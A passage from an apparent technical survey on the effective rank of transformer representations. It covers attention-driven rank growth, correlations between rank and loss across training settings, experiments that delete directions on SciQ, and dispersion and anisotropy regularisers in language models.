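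Attention can contribute to this growth because each head has its own value matrix. If the input has rank $r$, each of $h$ heads produces an output of rank at most $r$, and adding these to the skip connection gives a rank of at most $(h+1)r$. With eight heads, an input of rank 3 could reach rank 27 in one layer. Yu and colleagues prove a similar limit for singular values. With eight heads, for example, one attention layer can raise the 89th singular value to at most a constant times the original 11th, where the constant depends on the number of heads. These are upper limits, so they do not conflict with attention's tendency to average tokens. Several different value matrices can add more directions to an input that has very few than to a varied text.

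Yu and colleagues also compared the numerical rank of the query matrices in Chronos and T5, a language model of the same design. In T5, the rank rose with depth only when they counted just the largest singular values, because it was already near its maximum when they included smaller ones. They then trained versions of Chronos with low-rank attention matrices, allowing higher ranks in later layers. This cut inference time by 65% and memory use by 81% without reducing accuracy, so the forecasting task did not require full-rank matrices.

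Language models used for retrieval, which turn questions and documents into vectors so that a search can match them, can lose rank in their later layers. Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *ShiftRAG*, found low effective rank in the deep layers of Gemma 2, and even lower effective rank in models trained to both retrieve documents and generate text. Contrastive training for retrieval alone reduced the loss of rank but damaged the model's ability to generate text.

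To keep the tokens of a text distinct, Ko and colleagues add a penalty in the last layers:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\lVert G - I \rVert_F^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $G$ contains their cosine similarities. The penalty is zero for mutually perpendicular tokens and close to 1 for identical ones. Since cosine similarity ignores length, one massive activation has little effect on the penalty, though it can substantially change an effective rank computed from raw vectors.

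Position encoding can also change the profile. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that attention scores reflect the distance between tokens. Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models on 26 billion tokens of web text with rotary encoding and with no position encoding. The participation ratio fell in the middle and deep layers without position encoding but stayed higher there with rotary encoding, which also lowered perplexity from 16.78 to 15.20. The participation ratios were measured on the hidden vectors inside feed-forward blocks, so they are not direct evidence about compression valleys. Information about word order improves prediction in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement in perplexity came from the broader spectra.

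### Which profiles recur

The deep valley is the most consistent of these profiles. It appears in the Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families, and on code and prose as well as mathematics. It forms differently in Gemma 7B, where the first token's vector is long from the start and the other tokens' vectors shrink. But the first token dominates the measurements that show a deep valley, so they don't capture how varied the remaining tokens are.

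Once that influence is reduced, the models share no common pattern across layers. Effective rank rises with depth in some language models and falls in the last layers of others, and the studies use different models and formulas. The growth in Chronos depends on the data, since it starts from inputs that span very few directions. The effect of position encoding depends on the architecture, and the evidence for it so far comes from one pair of GPT-2 models.

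## Does a higher effective rank mean a better model?

Effective rank often rises as a language model improves, but it is not a reliable guide to quality. Across models trained with different settings, most of the correlation between rank and loss disappears once researchers control for those settings. In experiments that change dimensionality directly, researchers have improved some models by raising it and others by lowering it.

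### Correlations with loss

Jha and Reagen found some of the strongest correlations in their GPT-2 models with GELU, where higher dimensionality went with lower validation loss. They compared the loss at successive checkpoints with the spectra of the feed-forward layers, at eight feed-forward widths. Before the activation, spectral entropy and participation ratio both had correlations between −0.97 and −0.99 with the loss at every width. After the activation, the correlations ranged from −0.84 to −0.95.

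Each of these correlations comes from a single training run, in which the loss falls almost steadily, so any other quantity that changes steadily will correlate strongly with it. For example, if the loss drops by the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, its correlation with the logarithm of the step count is exactly −1, even though the step count doesn't explain what the model has learned.

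The sign of such a correlation can also depend on which object's rank is measured. Li and colleagues compared the RankMe of last-token vectors with accuracy on SciQ science questions across checkpoints of six Pythia and OLMo-2 models. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.89, so higher rank went with lower accuracy. The sign depends on whether the chosen spectrum widens or narrows as the model improves.

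Jha and Reagen also compared the trained models at all eight widths. With GELU, the correlations between the spectral measures and perplexity were −0.99 or stronger, and with SwiGLU they ranged from −0.85 to −0.97. In ReLU networks without LayerNorm, the correlation for spectral entropy was 0.03 before the activation function and −0.99 after it.

A wider block has more parameters, which tends to lower the loss, and more hidden units, which raises the maximum participation ratio. In the Pre-Norm GPT-2 models, the median participation ratio has a correlation of 0.99 with width, so comparing models of different widths can't separate the effect of rank from that of capacity. When the width is fixed, a higher participation ratio can accompany a worse perplexity, as it did for hyperspherical normalisation compared with spectral normalisation.

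Jha and Reagen suggest using short preliminary runs to choose between designs without training each one fully. But they compared final spectra with final perplexities, which doesn't test whether early spectra predict the outcome. They caution that their measures do not directly predict performance on downstream tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also found evidence in favour, in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*. They grouped 100,000 text segments by perplexity and measured the average cosine distance between the final-layer vectors in each group. In the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families, the vectors were more spread out for segments that the model predicted well. This compares texts within one model, so it does not show that a model with more spread predicts better. Cosine distance also shares the weaknesses of average cosine similarity as a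 measure of dimensionality.

They also compared models by adding the average distance between the output vectors for digits to the average distance between those vectors and the ones for everyday words. This score ranked nine Qwen models in the same order as their accuracy on a mathematics test. But the models differed in size, and some had received special training in mathematics, so the score may have reflected that training.

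### What happens when training settings vary

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small OLMo-style models in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, with 18 combinations of settings for each size. They mainly studied the output matrix, which converts a token's final vector into a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. Because this is a weight matrix, they measured representations separately, using the last token's final-layer vectors.

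The table shows rank correlations between effective rank and loss on text similar to the training data. A negative value means higher effective rank tended to go with lower loss.

| Factors removed | Output matrix | Final-layer representations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Model size and token count, by linear regression | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Model size and token count, by a fitted scaling law | −0.72 | 0.73 |
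| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Without any correction, the correlations for the two objects have opposite signs. The second and third rows differ even though both correct for the same two factors, probably because the fitted law did not fully remove the effect of those factors. After correction for all training settings, both correlations are weak. Adding either rank to a prediction based on size, computation and tokens explained less than 1% more of the variation in loss.

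The settings matter because they change rank and loss in different ways.

| Change in training | Effective rank of the output matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Depends on model size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | Rises | Rises |
| More training tokens | Rises | Falls |

Batch size confounds the last row's apparent support for high rank. Kulkarni and colleagues used larger batches for the longer token budgets, and larger batches raise rank by themselves. They suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and push the rows of the output matrix in similar directions.

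Effective rank is only loosely related to performance in individual models. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank of the output matrix ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Models of the two smallest sizes performed best with weak weight decay, which gave them low rank.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation for why some small Pythia models get worse late in training. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose as the output matrix's effective rank dropped sharply. A matching OLMo-style model, whose attention and feed-forward blocks run in sequence rather than in parallel, had neither problem. A version with smaller batches and less data reached a very low rank without its loss rising, so low rank alone doesn't cause the deterioration.

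A low effective rank may still have a drawback that ordinary loss doesn't show. Some of the 4-million-parameter models performed well despite an extremely low rank, but became much worse after quantisation, which rounds the weights to lower precision.

All these models are small, and the relationship may be stronger in larger ones. With the other settings controlled, the correlation for the output matrix was statistically significant only at 75 million parameters, where it was −0.48. That estimate comes from just 18 models.

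### Deleting directions

A count of dimensions does not show which directions a model uses. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy on SciQ after either removing the highest-variance directions from the representations or keeping only those. SciQ questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
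|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 23.2% | 32.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the top 50 directions changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Keeping only those 50 left the models slightly above chance. The models can therefore answer the questions using the low-variance directions, but not using the dominant ones alone.

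Keeping only ten directions is a much larger change than removing ten, though. Pythia-1B has a width of 2,048, so keeping ten deletes the other 2,038, and the model might perform poorly whichever ten are kept. Repeating both operations with ten randomly chosen directions would show whether a low-variance direction matters more than a dominant one.

The result is a problem for measures that depend mainly on the largest directions. Suppose the variances of 2,048 directions follow a power law with an exponent of 1. The top ten directions then hold 36% of the variance, and removing them raises the participation ratio from 41 to 294. The effective rank computed from eigenvalues rises less steeply, from 281 to 774. If a model with this spectrum behaved like those in the table, removing the top ten directions would increase its participation ratio sevenfold but hardly change its accuracy. Measures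 that give more weight to directions with little variance are less sensitive to this removal, but they can also count directions that contain only noise.

### Changing dimensionality directly

Kulkarni and colleagues observed rank but did not control it, and they call for experiments that vary rank while holding other factors constant. Several studies have come close to this by adding a term to the training loss that makes the representations more or less spread out.

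Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, did this while fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks. Their measure, IsoScore\*, takes several steps to compute, but it simplifies to a rescaled participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{IsoScore}^{*} = \frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}.$$

It is 0 when one direction has all the variance and 1 when all $d$ directions have equal variance. The researchers computed it from token vectors pooled over all layers and stabilised the estimate with a covariance matrix from a larger sample.

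Lowering the score gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 model-task combinations, mostly by less than one percentage point. Raising it usually hurt performance. The researchers tried several penalty strengths for each task, so their method had more chances to do well than the baseline. Most of the tasks also involved classification, which may favour vectors that cluster by class over vectors that spread evenly.

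Rudman and Eickhoff compared their penalty with an older one that lowers the average cosine similarity between vectors. The older penalty mostly moved the mean towards zero and could leave the participation ratio very low. In models fine-tuned with it to classify film reviews, the final-layer score was 0.004 to 0.007, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 4 to 6 out of 768.

This matters for interpreting Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*. They added a loss that pushes the tokens of each sequence towards different directions:

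$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}} = \ln \sum_{i \ne j} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi\tau}\right),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between tokens $i$ and $j$, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest pairs. They continued training four existing models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and also tried a penalty on correlations between features. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks.

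| Model | Ordinary training | Correlation penalty | Dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.95 | 35.41 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 38.55 | 38.81 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.93 | 46.62 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.57 | 55.01 | 55.68 |

The correlation penalty comes closer to changing participation ratio directly, since the ratio rises when correlations between features of equal variance weaken. It produced consistent gains, but smaller ones than the dispersion loss. In GPT-2, periodically resetting the token embeddings raised the average to 35.36, even though that method does not target the spread of the vectors.

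The researchers then trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens. The dispersion loss raised the average benchmark score from 34.84 to 36.01, with gains on six benchmarks and losses on four. Almost two thirds of the increase came from a 7.4-point gain on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Li, Li and colleagues also report that a training term that pushes vectors apart improved perplexity, both on text like the training data and on other kinds of text.

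These gains do not necessarily contradict the fine-tuning results. Predicting the next token requires a model to distinguish many contexts, while a classifier needs to separate only a few classes. The interventions also change different properties of the representations. Training could lower the cosine similarity between tokens by removing a vector they all share, while also lowering the participation ratio by concentrating the remaining variance in fewer directions.

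None of the experiments isolates the effect of rank, because each penalty also changes the vectors in other ways. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) uses a stricter control for gradients. Lowering the rank of the output matrix changes both the model's predictions and the gradient the matrix sends back, so the study kept the full-rank predictions, replaced only the returned gradient with a lower-rank version, and matched its size to the original. A similar control for representations would be a penalty that moves the vectors equally far without changing their effective rank.

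### Four explanations for a low rank

A low effective rank can come from a measurement artefact, a failure to train, an easy task or useful compression. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change the measurement, the task or the network.

Of the possible explanations for a low value, a measurement artefact is the easiest to rule out. Researchers can leave out the first token, subtract the mean, use more samples and compute a second measure. If the low value disappears, it was due more to the measurement than to the network, as may be the case in compression valleys. Rudman and Eickhoff show that too few samples can be enough to lower a score. An earlier version of theirs, which lacks the stabilising step, comes out too low unless the samples greatly outnumber the dimensions.

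If a network has failed to train, its loss should be no better than that of a trivial predictor, such as one that uses only token frequencies. If its token similarity is also near 1, collapsed tokens are a likely reason for the failure. Rank alone is not enough for this diagnosis, because some networks that start with collapsed representations still train well.

A network's effective rank may be low because its task is easy and requires few dimensions. We can test this by making the task harder without changing the network and seeing whether the rank rises. *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026) did this with networks that store pairs of items in a matrix and later retrieve them. In a $16 \times 16$ matrix, the learned effective rank rose from 2.4 with one pair to 8.2 with eight and 15.1 with sixteen.

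When the same study limited the rank during training, with four pairs in an $8 \times 8$ matrix, almost no retrievals succeeded with a limit of three, but 97% did with a limit of four. In *The Rank the Task Demands* (2026), networks learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, where theory gives the minimum rank for each task. Without a rank limit, the networks settled at effective ranks of 1.8, 2.8, 2.8, 3.8 and 4.7 for minimum ranks of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, although they had the capacity for higher ranks.

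These networks are much simpler than language models, and their tasks have a known minimum rank. Natural text can show the opposite pattern. *The Entropic Bound for Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on six kinds of text, including Shakespeare, Python code and music notation. The models had a higher attention rank on the kinds they predicted better (the correlation between loss and rank was −0.79), so a low rank on a text doesn't show that the text is easy.

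Compression is useful if the network could use more dimensions but performs better with fewer. To test for this, researchers can raise the rank and measure performance on new data. Performance should fall if the compression was useful, but should change little if the task is easy and the extra dimensions go unused. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) gives an example from world models, which learn to predict an environment so that an agent can plan in it. An existing method pushed the representations towards equal variance in every direction. Relaxing this constraint lowered their effective rank and improved planning in all four environments tested, and the gains were largest where rank fell most.

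Deleting the low-variance directions also tests whether a network has compressed its information into the dominant ones. If it has, its performance should drop only slightly. In the SciQ test, the language models' performance instead fell almost to chance.
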